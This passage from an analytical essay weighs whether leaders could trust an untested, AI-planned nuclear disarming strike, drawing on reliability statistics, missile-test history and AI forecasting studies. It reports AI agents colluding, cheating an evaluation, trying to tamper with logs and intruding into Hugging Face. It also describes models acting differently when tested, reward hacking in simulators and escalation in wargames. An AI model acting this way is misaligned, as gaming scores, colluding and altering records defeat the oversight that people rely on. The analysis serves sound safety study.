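If the parts fail independently and joining them creates no new faults, though, tests of the parts are as good as tests of the whole. Suppose engineers try each of the 300 parts 299 times, for a total of 89,700 trials, and nothing ever fails. They can treat the first trials of all the parts as one complete run, the second trials as another, and so on. That gives them 299 imaginary strikes without a failure, enough to support a reliability of 99 per cent for the whole system.

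A common-cause failure violates the assumption that parts fail independently. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one hidden fault ruins the whole attack, the chance of success cannot exceed 99 per cent, however good the parts are. With 300 parts that each work with probability 0.999, the shared fault lowers the chance of success from 0.74 to 0.73, which hardly matters. It becomes the main worry only once the parts are excellent, and by then more tests of the parts will not help.

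On the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main and backup guidance computers shared a software fault. The backup shut down because a number had grown too large for its software to handle, and the main computer, which was running the same software, shut down a fraction of a second later. Engineers had carried the software over from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, but Ariane 5 flew a different path. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

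Running different software on the backup helps less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 separately written versions of one program and ran them on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some cases are hard for everyone. A launcher parked under thick forest would probably be hard for two AI search systems to find, even if rival companies had built them.

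Engineers who wrongly assume that errors are independent can greatly underestimate how often a system will fail. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each answer, where each version fails once in a million runs. At one run per second, the chance of a wrong result in an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions' errors are independent, but could be as high as about one in 100 if they are not. Testing may not reveal the difference. In another of their examples, engineers could watch a set of programs for 100 years, see no joint failure and conclude that the errors were independent, when the true failure rate was more than 300 times higher than they thought.

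### Missiles that fly only over the test range

The United States has fired an operational ballistic missile with a live nuclear warhead only once, according to *The Evolution of Strategic Systems Programs Across 70 years*, a US Navy history (Hernandez, 2026). On 6 May 1962, in a test called Frigate Bird, the submarine USS Ethan Allen launched a Polaris missile towards Christmas Island in the Pacific. The warhead exploded as intended about 1,000 miles away, at a height of 11,000 feet, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*. A treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere the following year.

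Frigate Bird showed that the whole chain from submarine to explosion could work. But one success in one trial shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the missile works at least 5 per cent of the time. According to the Submarine Force Museum, the missile missed by 1.25 miles, or about two kilometres. A city would not have survived a miss of that size, but a missile silo would have.

Everything else Americans know about their missiles' accuracy comes from flights with dummy warheads. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) describes how the US Air Force ran these tests. It chose a missile at random from the force, brought it to alert in its own silo, and moved it to Vandenberg in California. A randomly chosen crew then fired it towards Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. A new type of missile got 25 to 30 such flights initially, then five to ten a year.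 Thirty flights without a failure would support a claim of only about 90 per cent reliability. The flights continue, and *How Vandenberg Became a One Stop Shop for Peace Activists* (Bowlus) reports one on 5 November 2025 that the Air Force had scheduled years in advance.

Critics doubted that missiles would be as accurate in a war as they were in tests over the Pacific. Senator Barry Goldwater, who preferred bombers, made missile reliability an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. Ten years later the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told senators that test flights from California were of little help in predicting missiles' accuracy on the way to the Soviet Union, so neither side could have high confidence in a first strike. Gravity varies from place to place, and a missile's guidance system cannot sense it directly, so engineers have to program in a map of it. The air over Kwajalein,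 where the test flights ended, is also among the calmest in the world. Soviet engineers had a further problem, since most of their test flights covered 6,500 kilometres and many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000.

Defenders of the missiles replied that engineers could measure each source of error separately and calculate its effect on a different route. That is a fair reply for errors that vary randomly from one missile to the next. Bunn and Tsipis worried more about errors that a whole group of missiles would share, such as a mistake in the gravity map or an unexpected wind over a missile field. They compared random errors in an attack with 2,000 warheads to 2,000 rolls of a die, which have a predictable average, and a shared error to a single roll for the whole attack.

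They worked out what this might do to a Soviet attack on the 1,000 American Minuteman silos, with two warheads aimed at each. Each line of the table adds a difficulty to those above it.

| Assumption | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Every missile works | 86% |
| Three in four missiles work | 72% |
| The first explosions disrupt some of the later warheads | 65% |
| Accuracy, reliability, explosive power and silo strength all turn out somewhat worse than the attacker expected | 45% |
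| All the warheads also share an aiming error of about 280 metres | 31% |

Some of these quantities could hardly be measured. No one had exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, and no one had tested how warheads would fare in the dust and wind from earlier blasts. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that such an attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 per cent of the American land-based missiles. They wrote that quoting the result to two significant figures was "grotesquely misleading".

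The American debate was mostly about whether the United States was vulnerable, but The New York Review of Books noted at the time that the accuracy officials attributed to Soviet missiles applied to American ones as well. Similarly, Leitenberg (2026) observes that the constraints that weaken an American attack on Soviet forces would also weaken a Soviet attack, leaving more American weapons intact.

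Better weapons can make many of these doubts irrelevant. Bunn and Tsipis give one working Soviet warhead a 63 per cent chance of destroying a silo. In the standard formula, halving a warhead's typical miss distance has the same effect as firing four working warheads instead of one, so the silo's chance of survival falls from 37 per cent to about 2 per cent. Bunn and Tsipis expected that missiles twice as accurate would destroy more than 80 per cent of the silos even if most other things went badly. *ICBM vulnerability*, an article in the *American Journal of Physics*, predicted that American silos would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s. The argument that untested attacks are hopelessly uncertain has therefore weakened over time for fixed targets. It never applied to submarines, which Bunn and Tsipis expected to remain invulnerable for the foreseeable future.

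### Who has the doubts

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, interviewed many of the people who built and argued about these missiles. He noticed that their doubts depended on how close they were to the work. Guidance engineers knew how much judgement went into the accuracy figures and were fairly cautious about them. Officers and managers who were committed to the missiles but did not produce the figures tended to trust them. People who were hostile to the programme or preferred bombers trusted the figures least. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

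The people who brief a president usually come from the middle group. A general presenting an AI system's plan might sincerely believe in it while the engineers who built the system had reservations that the president never heard. MacKenzie's curve is a rough sketch based on interviews, and some cases don't fit it, but it suggests that a leader should ask to hear from the engineers directly. Even that might not be enough with an AI planner, because the people who trained it might not know how it arrived at the plan.

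### Software for a single battle

The closest precedent for an untestable military computer system is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in 1983. Its computers would have had to pick out thousands of warheads among decoys, assign weapons to them and check the results within perhaps half an hour, in a kind of battle that nobody had ever fought. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on US Navy aircraft programs, joined a panel advising on the software in 1985, but he soon resigned and published his reasons.

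Parnas argued that software differs from most other engineering because testing a few cases does not show that those in between are safe. A bridge that can carry twelve tonnes can also carry eleven, but a program that copes with ten targets and with twelve may crash at eleven. Programmers find many of the worst faults when people start using a system, and then they repair it. The shield's programmers would not know what decoys the enemy would use, could not stage a realistic attack, and would have no time for repairs during the battle. Parnas accepted that the software might work, but claimed that nobody would ever have good grounds for trusting it.

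A group of computer scientists advising the programme, known as the Eastport group, replied at the end of that year. They agreed that the tightly centralised designs contractors were offering were a mistake, but thought engineers could build the software with a better structure. They proposed many loosely coordinated battle stations that would work largely on their own. Engineers could then test a few stations and infer how the whole shield would behave.

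Parnas answered that the stations would not really be independent. They would need one another's data to track targets, each would itself be a large and difficult software project, and they could affect one another in ways that no designer had planned. The two sides were in effect arguing about independence, the assumption that lets engineers combine tests of the parts into a judgment about the whole.

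Other supporters of the shield pointed to the American telephone network as proof that large, distributed computer systems could be very reliable. The telephone switches had an excellent record, and Littlewood and Strigini mention that they were required to be out of service for no more than three minutes a year. On 15 January 1990, one switch in AT&T's long-distance network restarted after a minor fault. Its messages to neighbouring switches triggered a mistake in their software and made them restart too. Every switch was running the same flawed update, and the trouble spread across the country for about nine hours. The failure shows that a loosely connected system can still fail all at once after years of real use, though it doesn't prove that Parnas was right about the shield, which the United States never built in the form he criticised.

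A disarming strike has one advantage over the shield, which is that the attacker picks the day and can call off the attack if a last check goes badly. Planners could also follow the Eastport group's advice and give separate missile units their own targets, so that a fault in one did not spread to the others. But the units would still have to fire at nearly the same moment, and all would depend on surprise, so a unit that fired early could alert the enemy to the rest.

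An AI planner adds another way for the strike to fail. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) defines reliability as the chance that a system finds a plan and carries it out before a deadline. It notes that AI planning software can fail to do this even when programmers have removed every bug. Today's systems are far more capable, but a planner that had to rework an attack in minutes because a few launchers had moved might still run out of time or settle for a plan it had not checked properly.

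### Warheads certified without explosions

The nuclear weapons laboratories are the best counterexample to this pessimism. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, but its laboratory directors still report to the president every year on whether the warheads are safe and reliable. They rely on a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties.

Scientists first list the steps a warhead has to go through to explode properly. For each step they work out the minimum it needs, the performance they expect, and how wrong they could be. Suppose the first stage of a weapon must release at least 5 units of energy to set off the second, and they expect it to release 8. The margin is 3. If they could be wrong by 1 unit, the margin is three times the uncertainty, which is comfortable. If they could be wrong by 3, the uncertainty is as large as the margin, and they have to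 change the part or learn more about it. Their information comes from supercomputer models, X-ray pictures of mock warheads as they implode, and old weapons that technicians take apart each year.

A National Research Council committee reviewed the method in 2008 and found the framework sound, but noted that it still depended heavily on expert judgement. So confidence in a system can be justified without complete testing. A leader who trusted only systems tested end to end would have to distrust much of the existing arsenal.

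But the laboratories can check their models against the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests, many involving the same designs or close relatives. The models are much less trustworthy further from that experience. Bunn and Tsipis describe a new warhead developed for the Minuteman III in the 1970s. Its designers had hundreds of earlier explosions to learn from, but the yield was well below the prediction in the first three tests, and they had to change the design before it reached full power in the fourth.

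Planners of a strike would have no data from earlier strikes. They could allow for error against silos by aiming extra warheads at them, but they could not do this for a submarine they had failed to find. An enemy who learned of the plan could also try to deceive them, whereas the plutonium in a warhead ages in much the same way whether or not the enemy knows.

The same difference explains some famous first-time successes. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design in a nuclear explosion, because physicists had tested its parts and trusted its simple mechanism. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope had 344 single points of failure, any of which could have ruined the mission, and it unfolded in space without a serious problem. If each item had a 0.999 chance of working, the chance that all of them would work was only 71 per cent, so NASA was either lucky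 or, more likely, had made most of them much more reliable than that. These cases are a reason to hesitate before calling a first-time success impossible, but no opponent had a chance to interfere with the mechanism in either case.

### A torpedo with three faults

The United States entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that often did not work. Each cost about $10,000, so the Navy had been reluctant to blow them up for practice. Its engineers had tried the secret magnetic exploder with a live warhead only twice, in 1926, and one shot had failed.

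Submarine captains soon reported that their torpedoes were passing under ships or hitting them without exploding. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the weapon, tended to blame the captains' aim. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood had crews fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Australia, and the holes showed that they were running more than three metres too deep. Peacetime tests had missed this partly because the practice heads were lighter than real warheads. The engineers' depth recorder also had the same fault as the torpedo's depth control, so both gave the same wrong depth.

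After the Navy corrected the depth, it found that the magnetic exploder was setting off many warheads too early. Crews switched it off in 1943, only to find that the ordinary contact exploder was faulty too. That July the submarine Tinosa hit a stopped Japanese tanker with one carefully aimed torpedo after another, and nearly all of them failed to explode. Lockwood's staff fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropped warheads from a crane, and found that a square hit, which captains tried hardest to get, usually crushed the firing mechanism before it could work.

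It took the Navy about 21 months of war to find all three faults, because each had hidden the next. Planners of a disarming strike would get only one attempt, so they could not find faults this way. The case also does not fit MacKenzie's curve, because the weapon's users doubted it while the people responsible for building it were sure of it. The captains had experience of real use, which no one in a disarming strike would have. The episode is one reason many officers value independent weapons testing, and one reason the Pentagon's 2025 cuts to its main testing office drew criticism.

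### Attacks on a command network

An attack on a rival's NC3 would be harder to validate than a torpedo. A test on the real network might look like the start of a war, and it could reveal the access that makes the attack possible. If the rival's technicians found the malware, they could remove it, repair the weakness and search for others.

Even checking that the access still works is risky. If each check had a 1 per cent chance of exposing the attacker, the attacker would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing the 299 clean trials that would support 99 per cent reliability without being discovered. Without checking, the attacker would have to hope that no routine upgrade had closed the way in since the last visit. A rival that discovered the intrusion might also leave the malware in place and feed it false replies, so that the tests kept succeeding.

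Planners can practise on a replica, and this has worked at least once. The United States and Israel reportedly tested the Stuxnet malware on centrifuges of the same type as Iran's before using it against the enrichment plant at Natanz, where it is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 machines. But Stuxnet's operators had months to work in, could release new versions, and could count the operation a success even if most of Iran's centrifuges survived. Malware in a disarming strike would have to work within minutes, on the first attempt, and the strike might fail if a commander could still reach one submarine.

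Cutting launch crews' connection to their missiles may not prevent a launch, as an accident in Wyoming showed. In October 2010, a hardware fault left crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base out of normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force said it could still have launched them by command from an aircraft. An attacker who caused the same fault on purpose would not have disarmed the missiles, even if every sign suggested that the attack had worked.

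### What better simulation could add

Running tests is much less of an obstacle than it used to be. Butler and Finelli had already noticed in the early 1990s that their pessimistic calculations did not apply to some systems that people use rarely and engineers can test fast. If a program handled one case a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough to establish even the extreme reliability that regulators want from aircraft software. A strike planner might seem to be an ideal example, because a leader would use it once and it could run millions of simulated attacks in a week.

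Engineers would still have to know whether each simulated result was right. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier work and agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. They argue that the main doubt then becomes whether one can trust the set-up that supplies the test cases and the standard used to judge the results. The laws of flight and many real flights provide that standard for an aircraft's autopilot. For a disarming strike, planners would have to use a model of the enemy, which they could not check against a real attack.

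Running the model more times does not correct a wrong assumption in it. A million simulated attacks that share the assumption amount to one roll of the dice, in Bunn and Tsipis's sense. Mathematical proofs have the same limit. Engineers have proved some small but important programs correct, and AI systems might do this for much larger ones, perhaps for an entire strike planner. But as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993, a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and someone still has to judge whether that description fits the world.

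Better simulation would still be useful. An AI system could vary thousands of assumptions and find the few on which success depended, so that spies and satellites could concentrate on those. It could predict the result of every missile test and naval exercise, giving outsiders a record to score. It could also play the defender and look for decoys and hiding places that human planners had not considered. Each of these would give a leader better reasons for trusting a plan or dropping it. The AI system would need testing too, but some AI systems have behaved differently when they recognised that they were being tested.

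As with missile defence, better weapons might do more for a leader's confidence than a better forecast, because an attacker with enough spare capability could be wrong about many things and still succeed. In Bunn and Tsipis's calculations, doubling a missile's accuracy made errors of 10 or 20 per cent almost harmless, which no amount of simulation could have done. This margin for error is the most serious challenge to Fearon's argument, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that complexity and the lack of real-world testing put a reliable strike out of reach.

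Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that engineers cannot apply a reliability figure from one environment to another. A defender that rearranged its forces every few months would keep changing the environment, and much of the attacker's evidence would be about a force that no longer existed.

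## Whether the AI's own assurance deserves belief

A leader who could not test a disarming strike might still trust the AI system that planned it, because AI systems have been right about many other difficult problems. By late 2026, they had solved some that had defeated specialists for decades. How far that record supports the system's assurance about a strike depends on how people confirmed the earlier answers.

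### Answers that people can check

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right without any hints, for an average of less than three dollars a problem. The organisers had at first marked several of those 49 wrong, but the physicists who had supplied the problems checked again and found subtle errors in their own solutions.

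AI agents have done even more in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI's AI solved in September 2026. OpenAI published the proof with a formal version that a computer program can check line by line.

A leader should take this record seriously. If a planning system and a staff officer disagreed about a missile's flight time, the officer would probably be wrong.

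But people can be confident in these results because they could check them. Each physics problem had a definite answer that was hard to guess, and a proof-checking program can verify a proof no matter who wrote it. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, so people can rely on a system much cleverer than they are. Leaders could check a strike plan this way only by carrying out the strike.

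The lack of a check also affects how good the planner can become. *Future-as-Label* (2026) found that training a model on the outcomes of real events made its forecasts more accurate and better calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities came closer to how often the events happened. Developers can't train a planner this way on disarming strikes because they have no outcomes to use.

Chandra and colleagues also point out that calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, chosen a question and made it computable. In planning a strike, that earlier work includes estimating how many submarines the enemy has at sea and predicting how its officers would react. Astra failed only one problem, which required working backwards from a curve to the equation behind it, with less information than the person who set the problem had. None of the five agents solved it. Inferring a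 rival's hidden deployments from scattered signals is a similar task, though a single, rather ambiguous problem is weak evidence.

Even a perfect checker can approve an answer to the wrong question. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Two of its answers took advantage of missing conditions in the written questions. One question did not say that a certain quantity had to be nonzero, and when it was zero, the equation imposed no real restriction. The proofs were valid, but people had to notice that they did not answer the questions mathematicians had meant to ask. Similarly, an AI planner could prove that an attack would destroy every launcher on its list, even though two launchers were missing from that list.

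### How often its forecasts come true

Khaitan and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the model could predict its own performance. They had it choose 100 problems that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving, and state a probability for each. They removed 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the question was faulty. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, while its stated probabilities implied about 54.

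| Stated chance of solving the problem | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model solved nine open problems in about three weeks, which was impressive, and its probabilities were useful for ranking the problems. But it solved only 24 per cent of those it had given at least a 75 per cent chance of solving, against 7 per cent of the rest. It was often confident because it had mistaken a plausible route to a proof for a complete one. A planner with the same flaw could help a general choose between two plans while greatly overstating the chance that either would work. The comparison is fairly close, since the model was also predicting its own success at things nobody had done.

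Some of the overconfidence probably came from letting the model choose the problems. Anyone who picks the most promising of many options will tend to pick one they have overrated, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. Suppose a system drew up 100 plans that each really had a 70 per cent chance of success, and its estimates had independent random errors of about ten percentage points. The best-looking plan would appear to have about a 95 per cent chance. A more powerful planner could search far more plans, which would make the problem worse unless its estimates also became more accurate.

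Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested AI forecasting more broadly, on public events. They asked eight recent models 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026, letting them search only material published before that date. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Always answering 50 per cent earns 0.25, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored only about 31 per cent lower than that. On 76 of the questions, the models did worse on average than if they had always answered 50 per cent, both with and without search tools.

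Astra's stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 6 percentage points on average, and those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 11. That would be accurate enough for many business decisions, but a leader who needs 99 per cent confidence in calm times has to know whether forecasts of 99 per cent come true 99 per cent of the time. The benchmark could not show this, because it groups all forecasts between 90 and 100 per cent together. Even 50 forecasts of 99 per cent would hardly settle whether the true rate was 99 or 97 per cent, since the expected number of misses would be 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

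Many events are unpredictable for everyone, so it is fairer to compare these forecasts with other forecasts than with perfect foresight. On 54 questions that also had prices on the prediction market Polymarket, Wang and colleagues found that the leading models did about as well as the market. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reported a less favourable result on 4,974 questions. The best model's error was 25 per cent higher than that of calibrated outside forecasts, and combining the models with those forecasts gave an error only about 3 per cent lower than the outside forecasts alone. This larger sample is a reason to doubt that models have fully caught up. But even a planner as good as the market would not be reliable enough, because no market estimates probabilities for a nuclear strike to within one percentage point.

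War may be one of the harder subjects to forecast. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, searching for information barely improved forecasts on geopolitical questions or made them worse, plausibly because much of what the models found was commentary and competing predictions. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested an older model, GPT-4o, on 120 cases in Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. GPT-4o missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model that used eleven numbers and was not given the countries' names caught all five, though its score implies about 17 false alarms. Newer models should do better, but the result shows that wide knowledge of a conflict does not guarantee a good warning.

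Models predict reasonably well when the same kind of task comes up repeatedly. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models predicted how often AI systems would succeed at computer-security tasks, and the published scores imply that the predictions were typically off by roughly 8 percentage points. That accuracy is useful for planning a cyber operation that allows several attempts, but it would still leave a large doubt about a plan that had to work the first time.

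### The same evidence under different names

A planner's estimate could also depend on beliefs that its users never see. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents a file of 843 invented records about a possible invasion: 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs. The agents had to estimate the attacker's chance of "decisive success", which Yang had set at 58 per cent. The numbers were the same whether the attacker and defender were China and Taiwan, Turkey and Cyprus, or two sides without real names.

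Most of the agents gave Turkey a better chance than China. They had leaned that way before seeing the data, and they had enough choice about which evidence in the file to trust that this belief could influence the result. One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave largely consistent yes-or-no answers in this task, so the fault is not inevitable.

Agents can reasonably use what they already know if the client wants a general opinion, since an invasion of Taiwan would differ from one of Cyprus. But a president who asked what the new intelligence showed would be misled, because the answer would also contain the system's earlier opinion of the Chinese armed forces. In a medical version of the experiment, Yang found signs of a worse problem. When an early result contradicted what the agents believed, they tended to run more analyses, and some ended with a method that gave the expected answer. More explicit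 instructions reduced the difference but did not remove it.

A president's staff could change the names in a plan's data and see whether the probability changed. This test would take little effort, but it would be hard to do convincingly with a real plan because a capable system would probably recognise Russia from the map and the missiles.

### Systems that game their tests

A planner might also earn a high score without a good plan. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had communicated without permission. Within four hours, they found a way to cheat on the evaluation.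 They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with its logs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

Developers would probably train a strike planner by scoring its plans in a simulator and rewarding those that left the enemy with no weapons. If a fault in the simulator made a submarine disappear whenever two explosions coincided, a plan that exploited the fault could look brilliantly timed. The planner could find such a plan without intending to deceive anyone, just by searching thoroughly for whatever earned a high score. A stronger planner would be better at finding such faults.

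Reviewers could look for the trick in the planner's logs and written reasoning. But the Hugging Face agents tried to tamper with logs, so a leader would have to be sure the planner could not alter the records used to check it.

These incidents show that an AI system may put great effort into getting a high score without doing the work, though they do not show that a typical AI answer is dishonest. People found and published them, which is how developers learn to prevent similar incidents. Such behavior matters less in mathematics, where a proof checker examines the proof itself, but the simulator score might be most of the evidence a leader had for a strike plan.

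### When the enemy supplies the data

The planner can make mistakes on its own, but a nuclear-armed rival would also be trying to cause them. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who thinks AI may favour the side that hides, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that more sensors and faster computers cannot reliably lift the fog of war. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons.

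One reason to doubt the AI's assurance is that some of its data will be false. Sensors break and enemies plant misleading reports, so the system has to decide which information to ignore. To do that, it needs a theory of what the enemy is faking. It cannot derive that theory from the data alone, because any data that seemed to support it might be fake too.

Greater intelligence may not help an AI tell decoys from real launchers. If Russia built a perfect decoy for each of its 198 mobile launchers, any suspected launcher would have a 50 per cent chance of being real, however capable the AI that examined it. An attacker could hit all 396 targets only if it had enough warheads. Decoys could also make the AI more confident. If it mistook one for the last missing launcher, it would report that the search was complete.

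Perfect decoys are hard to make, so better AI could help the attacker spot them. A decoy might have to give off the right heat and radio signals, leave the right tracks and follow a believable routine for months. The defender would also have to guess which of these the attacker was watching. But Lin argues that defenders know their own forces much better than an attacker does, and can test countermeasures against simulated attacks. That advantage seems real for a state that knows it is in danger, but it would be smaller for one that had not noticed the attacker's latest methods.

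Today's models may be fairly easy to mislead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier systems. In forecasting tests by Wang and colleagues, several models gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report than to a newer official statement. A planted report would probably also be specific, so it might mislead them in the same way. According to AI Frontiers, the Chinese military has already held wargames about how to "break intelligence" in battles between AI systems.

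Geist's other reason comes from the theory of computation. Several pictures of the battlefield may fit the same data. More data can rule some of them out, but it also gives the computer more to reconcile, and for some problems the work grows so fast with the amount of data that no realistic computer could finish in time.

Suppose satellites photograph 20 identical trucks on successive days, and a planner wants to know which sightings show the same truck. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair the sightings from two days, but a standard method finds the best pairing quickly. Nobody knows a method for matching three or more days together that is fast in every case. Most computer scientists believe none exists, and if they are right, a superintelligence could not find one either.

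Lin accepts the theory but gives two reasons why it may not protect a nuclear force. First, the results concern the worst possible cases, and real battlefields may usually be easier. Software could certainly match 20 trucks over three days. Second, a planner might accept an answer that is nearly the best. Whether that is good enough depends on the task, since a method guaranteed to find at least half of what the best method would find could miss 99 of 198 launchers. Such methods often do much better than their guarantees, but an attacker who counts on this is relying on experience again, against an enemy who may be trying to create a hard case.

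False data therefore seems a stronger objection than the difficulty of the calculation. A faster method or a simpler battlefield can make the calculation feasible, but no method can tell the real force from the fake one if both produce exactly the same data.

### Advice in a simulated crisis

An AI adviser might also influence the decision by describing the danger of waiting. Experiments with language models in imaginary crises give some idea of such advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models from 2025 play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 86 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. A model chose it deliberately once, and it happened twice more when the game randomly made a chosen action more extreme to simulate accidents.

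The models could surrender or make smaller concessions, but none did. When they became less aggressive, they only reduced the violence. In several explanations, they described backing down as a disaster for the country's reputation. An adviser that describes backing down this way could make a strike more likely without exaggerating its chance of success. In the earlier calculation, persuading a leader that the harm from waiting was 50 instead of 20 would lower the required confidence from about 81 per cent to 51 per cent.

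Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost all of them, but when it faced defeat by a fixed date it escalated sharply and won 75 per cent. Its opponents did not predict this. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted that it would only make another threat. A disarming strike would depend on predicting how enemy officers would behave under extreme stress, and these games suggest that a model could predict a rival well for weeks and then be wrong during the strike.

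Payne also summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

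These studies are poor evidence of what a real military adviser would recommend. Payne's models played leaders with assigned personalities, some of them risk-loving, in games that would end with a winner. He also did not ask them to judge whether a detailed plan for a disarming strike would work. The most useful finding is probably that small changes in the situation produced very different behaviour. This matters because developers could not test an AI planner in every crisis beforehand.

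### Reviewers, red teams and smaller wars

Other AI systems could check the plan for mistakes, and this kind of review can work. Khaitan and colleagues used one model to translate formal mathematical statements back into English and another to compare the translations with the originals. The review caught two mistakes in earlier drafts, including an omission that would have made one condition meaningless. But it relied on having an original text for comparison, and reviewers of a strike plan would not know the enemy's true deployments.

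Reviewers also help less if they make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they move together perfectly. Among human forecasters it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If every pair in a group of n forecasters has errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts is worth about as much as having

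n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, and a hundred are worth only 1.3. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 3.6.

Spiro tested models from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may differ more from one another. But Wang and colleagues found 28 questions on which none of their eight models beat a guess of 50 per cent. When every published forecast overestimated a film's opening, the models did too. Shared intelligence reports could mislead AI reviewers in the same way. Reviewers also might not stay separate. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another cooperated.

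A reviewer could still correct for the optimiser's curse by re-estimating the chosen plan's chances with a model that played no part in choosing it. Developers could also give reviewers different data and reward them only for finding faults. These steps would make agreement between systems more meaningful, though they could not add information that no one had collected.

Human red teams, whose job is to attack a plan, would make more varied errors. They do not have to be as clever as the planner, because finding a single fatal flaw is enough to stop the strike. Suppose the plan has a 20 per cent chance of containing such a flaw, and the team would find it 80 per cent of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 5 per cent. To lower it to 2 per cent, the team would have to catch about 92 per cent of fatal flaws.

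Planners could estimate what share of mistakes the team catches by hiding deliberate ones in other plans and counting how many it finds. But people can plant only mistakes they have thought of. A red team could also test the AI against a live opponent by hiding some of its own country's launchers and submarines for the AI to find, but the red team would be imitating the enemy's tricks from what spies had learned. And after the AI's corrections to the physicists' answers, people might hesitate to overrule it when they could not follow its argument.

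Breaking the plan into checkable steps would probably do more. Programs could verify the schedule, the flight paths and much of the software, and people could look up many of the facts. When Khaitan and colleagues' proof checker could not handle some piece of geometry, they wrote it into the proof as a named assumption. A planner could do the same, and tell the president that an attack would succeed if 40 listed assumptions were true. That would be much more informative than "97 per cent". Intelligence officers could argue about each assumption, and a president could see that several of them, such as the number of submarines at sea, depended on somebody's judgement.

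The remaining possibility is to build trust in the system through smaller operations. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to AI Frontiers, American forces used AI in a campaign that struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. If an AI planner were used in such campaigns, its developers could improve its calibration using outcomes against a real enemy. A long run of accurate predictions should give leaders some reason to trust it, particularly on questions such as how often missiles work or how quickly commanders notice an attack.

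Treating raids as small disarming strikes would still be statistically difficult, and AI makes it harder. A human staff that was careful in a hundred raids would probably try to be careful in a nuclear strike, but a model's behaviour might change once it detected that the operation was different, as GPT-5.2's did when a game had a deadline.

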